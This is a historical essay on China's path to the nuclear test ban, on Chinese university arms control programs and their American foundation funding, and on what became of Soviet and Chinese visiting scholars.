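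China exploded six nuclear devices between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its average rate since 1964, while its diplomats were negotiating the test ban in Geneva. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, take this pace as a sign of how strongly the army and the weapons scientists felt about finishing their work. They also note that China had tested about as fast in the late 1970s, with nine explosions in 38 months.

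### Diplomats against weapons scientists

The weapons institutes and much of the army argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign a test ban, though they did not oppose one in principle. The phrase comes from a 1997 paper by Sun Xiangli, an IAPCM physicist, which is also one of the main sources for the other side of the debate. The scientists pointed out that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing because it was spending heavily on other ways to check them. If it also built missile defences, China might no longer be able to retaliate with its small arsenal.

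The Foreign Ministry answered that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake. It also argued that a ban would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further and give China a calmer world in which to develop its economy. The two sides took more than two years to agree on a position. Even the Second Artillery, the secretive force that operates China's nuclear missiles, joined the discussions between agencies for the first time.

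A few people openly dissented. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions was unreasonable. Zou Yunhua, Zhu's assistant and a serving army officer, had written two years earlier that a ban was inevitable.

China's leaders sided with the Foreign Ministry, but only after the scientists had gained time. Chinese negotiators defended peaceful nuclear explosions and demanded strict conditions for on-site inspections, and Gill and Medeiros think these positions helped delay the treaty while testing went on. In early June 1996 Beijing announced that it would stop after one more test, and then gave up most of its objections. It declared a moratorium on 29 July, hours after the last explosion, and signed the treaty that September.

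It is uncertain how much the halt in testing set back the weapons programme. Experts from the weapons laboratories and the army said that it cut short their planned tests and hurt China more than the other nuclear powers. They expected it to stop or at least slow work on new designs, including warheads light enough for one missile to carry several. But in 1999 the Chinese government stated that it had mastered both the neutron bomb and the miniaturisation of warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, the tests of the 1990s mostly refined what the designers could already do. Both sides had a motive for their claims, since the laboratories wanted recognition for their sacrifice and the government was answering an American accusation that it had stolen warhead designs.

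### Did the scientists' talks bring China to sign?

Garwin credited the CISAC talks with helping bring about China's signature, but Gill and Medeiros put much more weight on international pressure. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended its grants to China after a test in May 1995, and three Central Asian states near the Chinese test site had lodged diplomatic protests. When Beijing announced its moratorium, it said the decision was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

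Some of this pressure came too late to explain the decision to accept a ban. Chinese officials said from the start of the negotiations, in January 1994, that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996. Gill and Medeiros infer that the leaders had accepted a ban in principle by 1993 or earlier, well before Japan acted. Japan also left its loans in place, which were worth far more than the grants. The protests probably affected the timetable more than the decision itself, and some analysts believe China cancelled a test in autumn 1995 to avoid losing more aid.

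A bigger problem for Garwin's claim is that most of CISAC's contacts were on the side that wanted more tests. If Americans had persuaded them that China could do without testing, we would expect the weapons institutes to have argued for signing early, but they asked for more time. The best counterexample is Zou, who studied arms control with Wolfgang Panofsky at Stanford and called a ban inevitable, but may not have welcomed one.

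The talks may still have helped the scientists prepare. They accepted early that a ban was coming and planned their tests around it, so by 1996 they had less reason to resist. But Zhu had made his forecast two years before Panofsky's meeting in Beijing.

Medeiros similarly concludes that the number of Chinese arms control experts in general grew mainly because China had joined international negotiations and needed people who understood the subject, with exchanges with Americans playing a smaller role. He does report one case in which an American apparently influenced the weapons institutes directly: Garwin's arguments about the dangers of proliferation seem to have done much to win the IAPCM's support for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty let China keep its weapons and continue testing them, so the institute gave up much less by supporting it than it would have by supporting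 a test ban.

### Learning, adaptation or a Chinese tradition

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, used the test ban to ask whether Chinese officials had changed their minds about security or only their tactics. In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), he found that China by then had arms control experts with links to the same American groups that had influenced Gorbachev. According to Gallagher, he still expected China to "free ride", meaning that it would benefit from American and Russian restraint without accepting limits of its own. He predicted, based on evidence up to autumn 1995, that China would negotiate seriously enough to protect its image but would not commit to a complete ban in 1996 if doing so would hold back its arsenal.

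Although Johnston had thought it unlikely, China then stopped insisting that the nuclear powers also promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It also agreed to let countries support a request for an inspection with evidence from their own satellites and seismic stations, although few countries had good ones.

Gallagher accepts that the prediction failed but does not think China had learned to value arms control as Americans did. In her view, Chinese officials kept their own ideas and decided that the superpowers were starting to adopt them. Washington and Moscow had agreed to large cuts and stopped testing, which roughly met the conditions China had set in 1982 for joining in. The officials also concluded that China needed no more tests for an arsenal meant only to deter nuclear threats and attacks.

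This falls somewhere between learning and adaptation. The officials believed something new about other countries, but they wanted much the same things as before.

Johnston expected China to have to choose between meeting the treaty deadline and finishing its tests. The weapons scientists made that choice easier by testing faster. This made Johnston's question harder to answer, because the signature alone is weak evidence of what the leaders believed.

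China's later conduct is better evidence. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US Senate voted against the test ban treaty in 1999, and the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defence in 2002. These events gave China more reason to test, but Gallagher points out that it kept to its moratorium. China may have been protecting its reputation, but it was also accepting a real limit on its weapons.

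Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues in *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025) that scholars judge China by the wrong standard when they treat theories drawn from US–Soviet experience as universal. In Wu's account, China developed its own arms control tradition as the much weaker side. Under this tradition, China protects the modernisation of its armed forces, puts building up military capabilities ahead of reassuring other countries and reducing risk, and keeps a great deal secret.

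The timing of the moratorium fits this description, since China finished its accelerated series first. The signature fits less well, at least if the weapons laboratories were right about how much they lost. Gallagher also believes China has its own approach, but she stresses its restraint: a small arsenal, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and more interest in what other countries intend than in how many weapons they have. Wu's account is less flattering, but it more easily explains why China has kept avoiding limits on the size of its arsenal.

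Wu does not defend the tradition as permanent. In an earlier article, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he urged Beijing to learn from the regular talks and openness that had helped the United States and the Soviet Union avoid miscalculation. In a September 2025 essay, he went further and discussed what both governments could do to make arms control more likely to succeed. Wu works at a university, and it is hard to know whether anyone inside the weapons institutes agrees with him.

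### What the expertise is for

Research on missile defence can help both diplomats and weapons designers. In the 1990s, American critics of missile defence from the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT warned Chinese colleagues that the most capable new systems for stopping shorter-range missiles would undermine the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Medeiros reports that Chinese nuclear and aerospace scientists then pressed their Foreign Ministry to raise the matter with Washington. The exchange had changed what China asked for in arms control talks, though in a way the US government disliked.

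At a conference in 2000 two Chinese researchers, one of them He Yingbo of CAEP, presented a paper on how far countermeasures reduce a defence's chance of hitting a warhead. Suppose, for example, that a missile releases one warhead and nine decoys that look just like it. A defence with four interceptors that never miss can destroy only four of the ten objects, so it has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the warhead. With 19 decoys the chance falls to 20 per cent. This result is useful both to a diplomat arguing that missile defences are a waste of money and to a missile designer deciding how many decoys to carry.

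Research on counting warheads is less immediately useful to the weapons programme. *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today* (Kulacki, 2014) describes a conference in Hangzhou that the IAPCM organised with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental group. Chinese and American experts presented early work on ways to keep track of each other's warheads without revealing how they are built. The American detector on the Soviet cruiser in 1989 had revealed too much. One remedy is a sealed instrument that analyses the radiation and shows inspectors only whether the object matches a warhead.

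China would need such methods if it ever joined negotiations on reducing nuclear weapons, which it still refuses to do. The laboratories seem to have committed only modest resources to the research, since most of the people who did it worked on it part-time. Kulacki was nevertheless encouraged that so many young scientists were at Hangzhou and that the laboratories were now spending their own money on a field American foundations had helped to start. He was not a neutral observer, because his employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, had helped to train some of those scientists.

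The experts' clearest effect was to help the weapons programme. They anticipated the test ban and secured tests that the programme might otherwise have lost. Political leaders overruled them when they decided to stop testing. The experts also gave those leaders an informed estimate of what China would lose under a ban, which made signing less risky. A test ban restricts new weapon designs but does not limit the number of weapons. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, written in the 1990s, Johnston thought that China already had the technical capacity to make its nuclear forces two to three times larger. China has since greatly expanded its arsenal without resuming tests.

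Little is publicly known about what the institutes' arms control groups did in 2025 and 2026, apart from the weapons establishment's continuing dialogue with CISAC. The government set out the official policy they work under in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, the white paper supports the test ban treaty but rejects Chinese reductions while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger. The version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names missile defence and military uses of space, cyberspace and AI as new challenges to strategic stability. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS 2025) concludes that Beijing cares more about catching up with the United States in deterrence than about arms control.

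The white paper appeared about a month after President Trump's order to resume nuclear testing. If American tests go ahead, China's leaders will have to decide whether to end their own moratorium, and they will need technical advice from the institutes that asked for more tests in the 1990s.

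## Chinese university programs and the American foundations behind them

The Chinese scientists who advised on the test ban worked for the weapons program, and until 1991 China had no university program that could provide advice from outside it. That year Shen Dingli, a physicist who had returned from two years at Princeton, and his colleague Zhu Mingquan started one at Fudan University in Shanghai. Peking University and Tsinghua University, both in Beijing, later started their own. American foundations paid for much of the programs' travel, conferences and training. The MacArthur Foundation, one of these funders, gave about as much to China's nuclear weapons design institute as to arms control work at the three universities. Most of the foundations' funding had stopped before a 2017 law put foreign foundations under police supervision.

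### The three programs

Fudan's Program on Arms Control and Regional Security is part of the university's Center for American Studies, which the physicist Xie Xide founded in 1985. By 2002 the program taught about five courses to undergraduate, master's and doctoral students, according to Medeiros. The Lowy Institute's *Shen Dingli* lists "Science/Technology and National Security" among Shen's graduate courses. Zhu published a book on nuclear proliferation in 1995.

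The Union of Concerned Scientists credits its summer symposium with leading to the first arms control program at a Chinese university. Small Chinese delegations had attended since 1989, and the organisers invited Shen in 1991. But by then Shen had spent two years studying arms control at Princeton, which probably mattered more than a meeting of about ten days.

Many of Fudan's master's graduates in international politics joined the Foreign Ministry, several of them in its arms control department, and others went to work for the army. In December 2000 the Ministry of Education made the Center for American Studies one of its key research institutes. The center also advises government agencies, as Sun (2020) notes in *American Studies in China*.

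Han Hua founded a Center for Arms Control and Disarmament at Peking University in 1997, according to KEI's *Hua Han*. She has taught arms control, nonproliferation and nuclear deterrence in South Asia. Her colleague Zhu Feng published a 700-page book on missile defence in July 2001.

Tsinghua's program began in 2001 under Li Bin, who had come from the weapons institutes. *The Arms Control Program at the Institute of International Studies, Tsinghua University* (2002), the program's description of itself, lists three resident members, three part-time researchers and four master's students. In their first year they published about ten papers on missile defence and other subjects, in Chinese and foreign journals. They also advised policymakers and appeared often on Chinese state television.

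The program soon reached beyond its own students. From 2002 to 2008 the Ford Foundation paid for a summer symposium at Tsinghua, and in 2008 a winter course trained scholars from nearly 30 universities. *The Ford Foundation and the development of international relations in China* (Huo, Parmar and Perez Mena, 2026) also reports that the army and the nuclear weapons industry sent officials to train there.

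### What a university researcher can see and publish

All three universities belong to the state. Medeiros calls their researchers "non-government" because they do not work for an agency that makes arms control policy, and no ministry routinely orders reports from them. The government can still pressure them financially and politically.

They also had less access than researchers in the weapons institutes. In the 1990s COSTIND brought together 10 to 20 leading arms control experts every month or two. They came from the weapons institutes, the army, the aerospace industry and government research institutes, but not from any civilian university. COSTIND's information centre also published several arms control series for internal circulation, including a yearbook on American missile defence.

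A university researcher can publish more of what he knows than a weapons scientist can, but he has to work from public information. Suppose both want to estimate how much plutonium a country has made, which matters for a treaty to end production for weapons. A production reactor makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A hypothetical 500-megawatt reactor would therefore make about 135 kilograms a year if it ran for 300 days, but 90 kilograms if it ran for 200, and the difference is enough for about ten warheads. The weapons scientist may be able to look up the reactor's operating record, while the university researcher has to infer it from memoirs, satellite images and whatever officials have let slip.

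American missile defence was an easier subject because American officials and their critics published so much about it. Fudan University's Center for American Studies lists American security strategy, American deterrence theory and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among its program's research interests, but not China's own nuclear forces. That may be because the program belongs to a centre for American studies. But Medeiros found that Chinese journals also seldom discussed China's own arms control policies until the late 1990s.

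Li left the weapons design institute in 1999 to set up a small research group at a Beijing college. The Nautilus Institute's *Li Bin* reports that the Ploughshares Fund paid for his work there. He could choose his own subjects, but he depended on a foreign donor until Tsinghua hired him.

As university experts began to talk to journalists and foreigners, the government tried to coordinate what they said. In August 2001 it set up the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which answered to the Foreign Ministry, although state media presented it as China's first non-governmental organisation for disarmament. According to Medeiros, the association was meant to pass official positions to scholars, coordinate their research topics and send their findings to the ministry.

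### Where the American money went

The MacArthur Foundation publishes its grants by recipient, and its page *Fudan University, Center for American Studies* lists five grants to the Fudan program. The other figures below come from the foundation's pages *Beijing University, Peking University*, *Peking University, School of International Studies, International Security Program*, *Tsinghua University Institute of International Studies* and *Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics*. These figures exclude grants for libraries, journals and regional security.

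| Recipient | Years of grants | Total for arms control and related science |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan | 1994–1999 | $250,250 |
| Peking University | 1996 and 2005 | $174,000 |
| Tsinghua | 2001 and 2005 | $300,000 |
| IAPCM, the weapons design institute | 1988–2005 | $730,400 |

The three universities together received $724,250, slightly less than the IAPCM. Zhu Guangya had declined to seek foreign money for arms control research, but the IAPCM, which designed China's warheads, accepted 11 MacArthur grants. Most of this money paid for conferences, travel and information exchanges among scientists. The foundation had a good reason to start with the institute, since in 1988 no Chinese university had an arms control program and the institute's scientists had the government's attention.

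By 2005 the MacArthur Foundation wanted more experts outside the weapons complex. Its *MacArthur Awards More Than $1 Million* (2005) announced seven grants to increase the number of Chinese specialists who could advise on security and to strengthen their links to policymakers. Peking University was to use part of its grant to create posts for scientists and engineers in its School of International Studies. Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, received $92,000 for a two-year study of the danger of space debris. In January 2007, before the two years were up, China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The researchers may have understood the danger well, but the military either did not consult them or went ahead anyway.

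Ford worked on a broader scale. In 1988, under a special agreement with the State Council, China's cabinet, it became the first international non-governmental organisation to open an office in Beijing, according to China Development Brief. From 1984 to 1992, it provided about half of the $4 million budget of an American committee for international relations studies with China. The committee gave fellowships to 102 Chinese scholars, 39 of them for doctorates. Ford also backed Fudan's 1997 and 1999 strategic dialogues with the US National Defense University and sent nine Tsinghua doctoral students abroad.

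Some of Ford's larger arms control grants went to the Foreign Ministry's new association. The Ford Foundation's *For training workshops, research and publications to educate Chinese companies* records $360,000 in June 2007 to teach firms about export controls and monitor their compliance. Two more grants, *For the first phase of a multi-year program of research exchange* (2012) and *For research and workshops on export control legislation* (2013), added $180,000. China had already accepted these controls in principle, so the training could affect companies' behavior without changing anyone's mind about policy.

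Other funders are harder to trace. The Ploughshares Fund paid for research materials and travel for Shen and Li. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had supported the Russian reference book on nuclear forces, helped fund the Carnegie Endowment's Non-Proliferation Project, but that money went to an American institute that studied China. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation gave $100,000 to the Foreign Ministry's think tank for meetings of American and Chinese experts, according to the foundation's *The China Institute of International Studies*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative took part in events such as the IAPCM's Hangzhou conference on counting warheads.

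### Courses in Monterey and a travelling summer school

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, trained people who were already making Chinese policy. Starting in 1999, it hosted four staff members a year from the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. They stayed for three or four months, took classes and wrote research papers. For many it was their first formal training in arms control, and some soon became division directors or took leading roles in Chinese delegations to the United Nations.

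In 2000 the center also held a two-week course, taught in Chinese, for 10 to 12 university professors, and repeated it in 2001. Nanjing, Jilin and Harbin universities then began teaching arms control. Medeiros, who reports these results, worked for the center. He does not show that the officials rose because of their training, and the ministry may have sent its most promising staff.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies kept up its official contacts for years. Its *Eighth US-China Conference on Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation* (2016) shows participants from the Chinese Foreign Ministry, the US Department of Energy and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

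The Union of Concerned Scientists concentrated on younger researchers. Almost 50 Chinese participants had attended its symposium by 2001, and their employers included the three universities, the missile industry and both weapons institutes. Fudan hosted the meeting in 1992, 1999 and 2009, Beihang in 1996 and Tsinghua in 2004. At the Beihang meeting, the organisers found that most of the Chinese researchers did not know of others in China working on similar problems. Secrecy and rigid divisions between agencies had kept them apart until the Union, a foreign organisation, introduced them.

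### Did American money spread American thinking?

Huo and colleagues argue that Ford did much more than pay for training. They draw on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's concept of "hegemony", a dominant group's ability to win others over to its aims, largely by persuasion. They say Ford waged a "war of position", a slow effort to move Chinese scholars and institutions away from revolutionary Marxism and into an American-led order. They prefer this theory to the idea of an epistemic community because they think the latter treats experts as neutral problem solvers and leaves out whose interests their knowledge serves.

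Research in the Ford Foundation's archives found that it had funded at least 10 of the 25 leading Chinese theorists of international relations. The discipline also came to look American. Chinese publishers translated two Western works on international relations between 1978 and 1990, and 74 between 2001 and 2007. A study of reading lists at Fudan, Nankai and Zhejiang universities from 2009 to 2016 found that 43 per cent of the authors had American doctorates and 17 per cent had trained in China.

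These figures show that American scholarship spread, but not how much of the change Ford caused. China sent about a million students abroad between 1978 and 2006, and its government wanted specialists who understood the international organisations it was joining. Ford also tended to choose scholars who were likely to do well without it. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that China would probably have opened up anyway, and call their account of a China without Ford speculative.

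They also provide much of the evidence that Chinese scholars kept their own positions. American money helped Chinese scholars develop alternatives to American theories. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua, a Ford grantee who argued that theory should be scientific and testable, drew on ancient Chinese political thought to develop "moral realism". This theory treats a state's political leadership and reputation as sources of power, and Yan used it to criticise American double standards. MacArthur spent $345,000 on two Tsinghua journals of international politics, one of which later published his work.

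Arms control experts likewise borrowed American methods without adopting American policies. After the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, Fan Jishe of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences attributed the vote largely to partisan infighting. Earlier Chinese writers had tended to see a single American plan for domination behind every such decision. But one of Tsinghua's 2001 papers on American missile defence was titled "China Will Have to Respond". It supported Beijing's position with arguments that were easier for Americans to follow.

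Huo and colleagues report that more than 85 per cent of Ford's grants in China between 2002 and 2009 went to state-linked institutions. Ford could hardly have reached policymakers otherwise. Relying on these institutions also meant that the people Ford trained needed the state's approval to use what they had learned.

### The 2017 law on foreign organisations

China's legislature passed a law on foreign non-governmental organisations in April 2016 that took effect on 1 January 2017. The law covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profit bodies from outside the mainland and gives them two ways to work in China.

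An organisation that wants an office must first find an official sponsor, a state body from a published list that agrees to supervise its work. It then registers with the police, at the Ministry of Public Security or a provincial department. Every year it must get the sponsor's approval for its plans and submit audited accounts. An organisation without an office can run a temporary activity for up to a year through a Chinese partner, such as a state university. The partner obtains the necessary approvals and notifies the police at least 15 days in advance.

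The law allows work in fields such as education, science and technology, health, environmental protection and disaster relief. It does not mention arms control, so a foundation would have to present a nuclear policy course as education or science. The law also bans foreign organisations from funding "political activities" but does not define them. The police may question staff, inspect offices, copy documents and examine bank accounts.

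A foreign organisation may not fund anyone in mainland China unless it has registered an office or filed a temporary activity. The Ploughshares Fund could no longer pay for a professor's books and travel without first doing one of these. China's law made foreign donors seek permission, unlike Russia's laws, which stigmatised the Russians who took foreign money.

The law restricts universities less, because it leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, and between research institutions in natural science and engineering, to separate regulations. It also applies only to activities in mainland China, so it did not prevent Monterey from teaching Chinese officials in California.

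Later security laws made the work itself riskier. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, extends beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on "national security and interests". Since May 2024, a revised secrecy law has also required state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning unclassified information that could do harm if disclosed. A researcher who estimates plutonium stocks from public sources cannot easily tell which information these laws cover. Igor Sutyagin faced the same difficulty in Russia.

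### Funding and contact up to 2026

The Ford Foundation had begun to withdraw well before 2017. Its *Final support for the Institute of International Studies* records $120,000 for Tsinghua in March 2009. Four months later, the foundation approved $110,000 for the weapons design institute's arms control program, under the title *Final support for a series of international conferences, seminars and bilateral exchanges*.

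MacArthur turned to regional diplomacy. Between 2008 and 2011 it gave Peking University's Center for International and Strategic Studies $2.1 million (MacArthur Foundation, *Peking University, Center for International & Strategic Studies*), nearly three times what it had given all three universities for arms control. The center coordinated research on Asian security institutions and alliances. In 2021 MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field, which also hurt the American groups that had worked with Chinese experts.

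Ford could evidently still fund scholars at Chinese universities after the 2017 law, though under more suspicion at home. The Ford Foundation's *For the School of International Studies to foster a community of scholars* records $200,000 for Peking University in June 2024, to study China's part in global governance and development. In *Ford Foundation paid CCP allies millions to aid China's global influence operations*, the conservative Washington Examiner puts Ford's grants to the university since 2020 at roughly $5 million and objects that the university also does research for the Chinese navy. Ford chose to fund subjects other than nuclear weapons. The law may have influenced that choice, but it cannot explain why the final grants came in 2009.

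Some technical contact continued with little need for foundation money. *Princeton-Tsinghua-Wuhan Arms Control Seminar Topic* (2024), from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, lists seminars that began in July 2020, during the pandemic. The first was on missile defence, and later ones covered the New START treaty and how China and the United States could avoid an arms race through greater openness. The list ends in June 2023, the month before the revised counter-espionage law took effect, though the timing may be a coincidence.

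Chinese universities have moved closer to their government. Fudan University's Institute of International Studies, where Shen was deputy dean, describes itself as a "key cooperative research institute" of the Foreign Ministry for 2025–2027.

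## What became of Soviet and Chinese visiting scholars

Shen Dingli and Li Bin, who were among the first visiting fellows Frank von Hippel brought to Princeton, started the arms control programs at Fudan and Tsinghua. Other visitors to American universities went back to army institutes and the Chinese weapons bureaucracy, and some settled in the West. Hua Di, a missile specialist who had worked at Stanford since 1989, returned to China in January 1998, and the police arrested him soon after he arrived.

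By 2000 more than 20 Chinese had taken part in the visitors' program at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control, usually for a year, according to Medeiros. The summer symposiums that began in Moscow in 1989 had drawn more than 500 people from many countries by 2019, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports. The table lists 12 people whose careers are fairly easy to follow.

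| Visitor | Home institution | Time abroad | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan Zhenqiang | Chinese army's National Defence University | Stanford, early 1980s | Led arms control research there |
| Zou Yunhua | COSTIND | Stanford, with Wolfgang Panofsky | Wrote on the test ban |
| Shen Dingli | Fudan University | Princeton, 1989–1991 | Co-founded Fudan's program |
| Li Bin | IAPCM, the weapons design institute | Princeton, 1990s | Founded Tsinghua's program |
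| Zhou Guangzhao | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Virginia Tech, mid-1980s | President of the academy |
| Hua Di | Missile industry, then a Beijing think tank | Stanford, 1989–1998 | Imprisoned in China |
| Hui Zhang | Trained in nuclear physics in Beijing | Princeton, then Harvard | Stayed in the United States |
| Tong Zhao | Beijing city government | Georgia Tech and Harvard | Worked in Beijing, then Washington |
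| Anatoli Diakov | Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology | Summer symposiums | Directed the Moscow centre |
| Pavel Podvig | The same Moscow institute | Princeton | Built his career abroad |
| Oleg Bukharin | The same Moscow institute | Princeton, 1990s | Co-wrote the book on Russia's arsenal |
| Alexander Yakovlev | Soviet Communist Party | Columbia, 1958–1959 | Adviser to Gorbachev |

Zhou and Yakovlev did not go to the United States to study arms control. Accounts of the other scholars seldom include who paid for their stays.

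### Going home

Medeiros credits the early Stanford visitors with founding several of China's first arms control research programs, at the National Defence University, COSTIND's information centre, a Foreign Ministry think tank and the Institute of American Studies in Beijing. Former visitors told him that Stanford had done much to introduce them to Western thinking on arms control. They were speaking to an American researcher, often many years later, and had reason to be polite about their hosts.

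China's diplomatic service was training arms control experts at the same time as Stanford was. Pan Zhenqiang spent a year at Stanford in the early 1980s, then made arms control a regular subject of research at his university. In a 1996 book he argued that the army needed such research for its own security assessments. He also spent 1982 in Geneva with China's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, and Medeiros writes that he drew on both experiences. Gu Guoliang, who headed the new arms control centre at the Institute of American Studies, had been a diplomat in Britain and Geneva for several years.

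Zou Yunhua had more direct access to power than most visitors, but she had it before she went abroad. By Wang's account, she was already Zhu Guangya's assistant in May 1988 and went to Stanford's accelerator laboratory only later. Her stay there may have improved the advice she gave Zhu.

Li Bin had trained in the weapons institutes' own arms control program, so he might well have made a career in the field without Princeton. Shen, who arrived as a physicist, is a better example of a changed career. He also had a favourable place to return to at Fudan, where the founder of the Center for American Studies, Xie Xide, had a doctorate in physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

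Some visitors who had come for other purposes helped arms control exchanges. Zhou Guangzhao was a visiting physicist at Virginia Tech a few years before he chaired Panofsky's first meeting with the Chinese bomb designers. Evgeny Velikhov often visited Princeton's plasma physics laboratory to discuss fusion. Von Hippel and Kurokawa record that Velikhov was wearing a Princeton tie when von Hippel first met him in Moscow in November 1983.

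### Settling in the West

Podvig went to Princeton after the arrest of his co-author Igor Sutyagin, and in 2019 von Hippel still described him as a colleague in the university's program. Podvig had translated for von Hippel the KGB's transcript of the 1987 conversation in Andrei Sakharov's apartment. American researchers gained a colleague who could read such documents and who understood the Russian nuclear establishment.

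Hui Zhang, a nuclear physicist, moved from Princeton to Harvard in 1999, where he has published detailed estimates of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium China has made, a subject that researchers in China have mostly avoided. Tong Zhao returned to China after his fellowship at Harvard and worked at the Carnegie Endowment's centre in Beijing, but later moved back to the United States. Both can write more freely about Chinese nuclear policy than colleagues in Beijing can, but Chinese officials are less likely to ask them for advice.

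The Soviet scientists who had worked with von Hippel's group in the 1980s also went separate ways. Roald Sagdeev married Susan Eisenhower, the president's granddaughter, and moved to the United States. Andrei Kokoshin became deputy defence minister under Boris Yeltsin. Von Hippel had at first been wary of Kokoshin, whom he suspected of reporting on Velikhov to the intelligence services. An American choosing the most promising partner in 1983 might easily have passed over Kokoshin.

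### Hua Di's return to Beijing

Hua Di knew more about Chinese missiles than an ordinary academic visitor. According to Newsweek's *Spy for Spy Justice*, he graduated from an aeronautical institute in Moscow in 1960, spent 24 years in China's aerospace industry and moved to a Beijing think tank in 1984. A year or two later, the Stanford political scientist John Lewis came to Beijing to write a history of China's strategic weapons, and Chinese leaders chose Hua as his guide to the missile programs, so Hua had official approval when he began talking to Americans about missiles.

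Hua lost that approval in May 1989, when he signed a petition against the curfew in Beijing. The petition described a secret meeting at which Deng Xiaoping had allegedly pushed the curfew through. Police came to arrest Hua on the night of 3 June, but he happened to be on a train to Moscow. He found refuge with Lewis at Stanford, and the two wrote about the history of Chinese missiles. In 1992 Hua reported the existence of the DF-21, an intermediate-range missile, in the journal *International Security*. He later told Newsweek that officials in Beijing felt he had revealed everything they were doing.

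Some American conservatives instead suspected him of spying for China. He had been close to the leaders of a Chinese campaign to acquire Western technology for the armed forces.

In 1997 Hua met Chinese security officials in Hong Kong to ask whether he could safely go home. They complained that he had leaked secrets, but praised his patriotism and assured him they no longer regarded him as a defector. Stanford Magazine's *A New Trial Brings New Hope* also reports the Ministry of State Security promised he would be safe. The magazine says he went back for a family funeral, while Newsweek says he had already missed his mother's funeral and was homesick. Two operations for breast cancer delayed the trip. When he reached Beijing in January 1998, friends gave him a hero's welcome, and the police arrested him less than a week later.

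A Beijing court tried Hua in secret on 25 November 1999 and sentenced him to 15 years for revealing state secrets, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Hua Di*. Lewis and Condoleezza Rice, Stanford's former provost, said that he had used only publicly available documents. Sutyagin made the same defence in Russia, without success. The defence is harder for a former insider to make, because someone who has worked on missiles for 24 years knows which published claims are true and can reveal this by repeating some and leaving out others.

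In March 2000 a higher court overturned Hua's conviction. *Scholar Hua Di's conviction in China overturned on appeal* (O'Toole, 2000) quotes Lewis as saying the judges found the evidence insufficient or unclear. The Committee to Protect Journalists called the reversal extraordinary and thought it was a response to international pressure. President Clinton had objected to Hua's imprisonment, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had raised the case in Beijing.

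The pressure did not free him. In 1999, Westerners close to his family hoped for a sentence of no more than four years and release on medical grounds after a few months. After a retrial in November 2000, the lower court sentenced him to 10 years, which the outside world learned only when a relative told foreign reporters three months later. The authorities rejected requests for medical parole, and he was still in jail nine years later, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

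The best account of Hua in detention is second-hand and comes from Song Yongyi, a librarian and historian at Dickinson College in Pennsylvania, who was arrested in Beijing in August 1999 while collecting documents on the Cultural Revolution. O'Toole (2000), in *Freed China scholar believes Stanford's jailed scholar both ill and innocent*, reports the talk Song gave at Stanford after his release. Song had been in the next cell and never met Hua, but some of Song's cellmates had shared a cell with Hua. They said that Hua believed his cancer had spread, and that he had twice fallen unconscious and been taken away by ambulance.

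Stanford graduate students who studied China asked Song how they could avoid being detained as he had been. He said the police had told him they would have released an American citizen after 12 hours. Song and Hua were both Chinese citizens living in the United States. Lewis had worked on the same missile history as Hua, but Hua ran the greater risk by going back to China.

### Yakovlev's year at Columbia

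Alexander Yakovlev is the most famous former exchange student in this history. He was a party official and a wounded war veteran when he went to Columbia University in 1958 under the first US-Soviet cultural exchange agreement. In the 1980s he became a leading advocate of Gorbachev's policy of openness. In February 1987 he advised Gorbachev to stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to American missile defence.

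Yakovlev gave this advice nearly three decades after his year in New York, so it is hard to attribute it to that year. After Columbia, he returned to the party's propaganda department, and he was still publishing harsh books about American foreign policy in the 1980s. In 1972 he offended powerful colleagues by attacking Russian nationalism in print, and the leadership sent him as ambassador to Canada, where he stayed for ten years. Gorbachev visited in 1983, the two men talked at length about what was wrong with the Soviet Union, and Yakovlev was soon back in Moscow running a major research institute.

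His decade in Canada and his friendship with the next Soviet leader explain his influence at least as well as his year at Columbia. The year may have made him more curious about the West or better able to judge it, but little in his conduct in the 1960s suggested this. An evaluator would probably have considered the exchange a failure in 1970 but a great success by 1987.

The Soviet authorities also chose whom to send, and they had their own purposes. Oleg Kalugin, another Soviet student at Columbia that year, was a KGB officer.

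### Why success stories mislead

Four of the 12 people in the table led or founded an arms control program, but that share cannot be typical. About 70 Chinese participants had attended either the Stanford program or the summer symposiums by 2001, assuming nobody attended both. If a third of them had gone on to lead programs, China would have had more than 20 programs, and Medeiros describes far fewer.

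Successful people are easier to find, so tracing former fellows can overstate how many became influential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people hold a fellowship and 20 of them become influential. A researcher looking for them 20 years later might find 16 of those 20, because they publish, give interviews and appear on delegation lists, but only 16 of the other 80. Half of the people found would be influential, compared with one in five of all the fellows.

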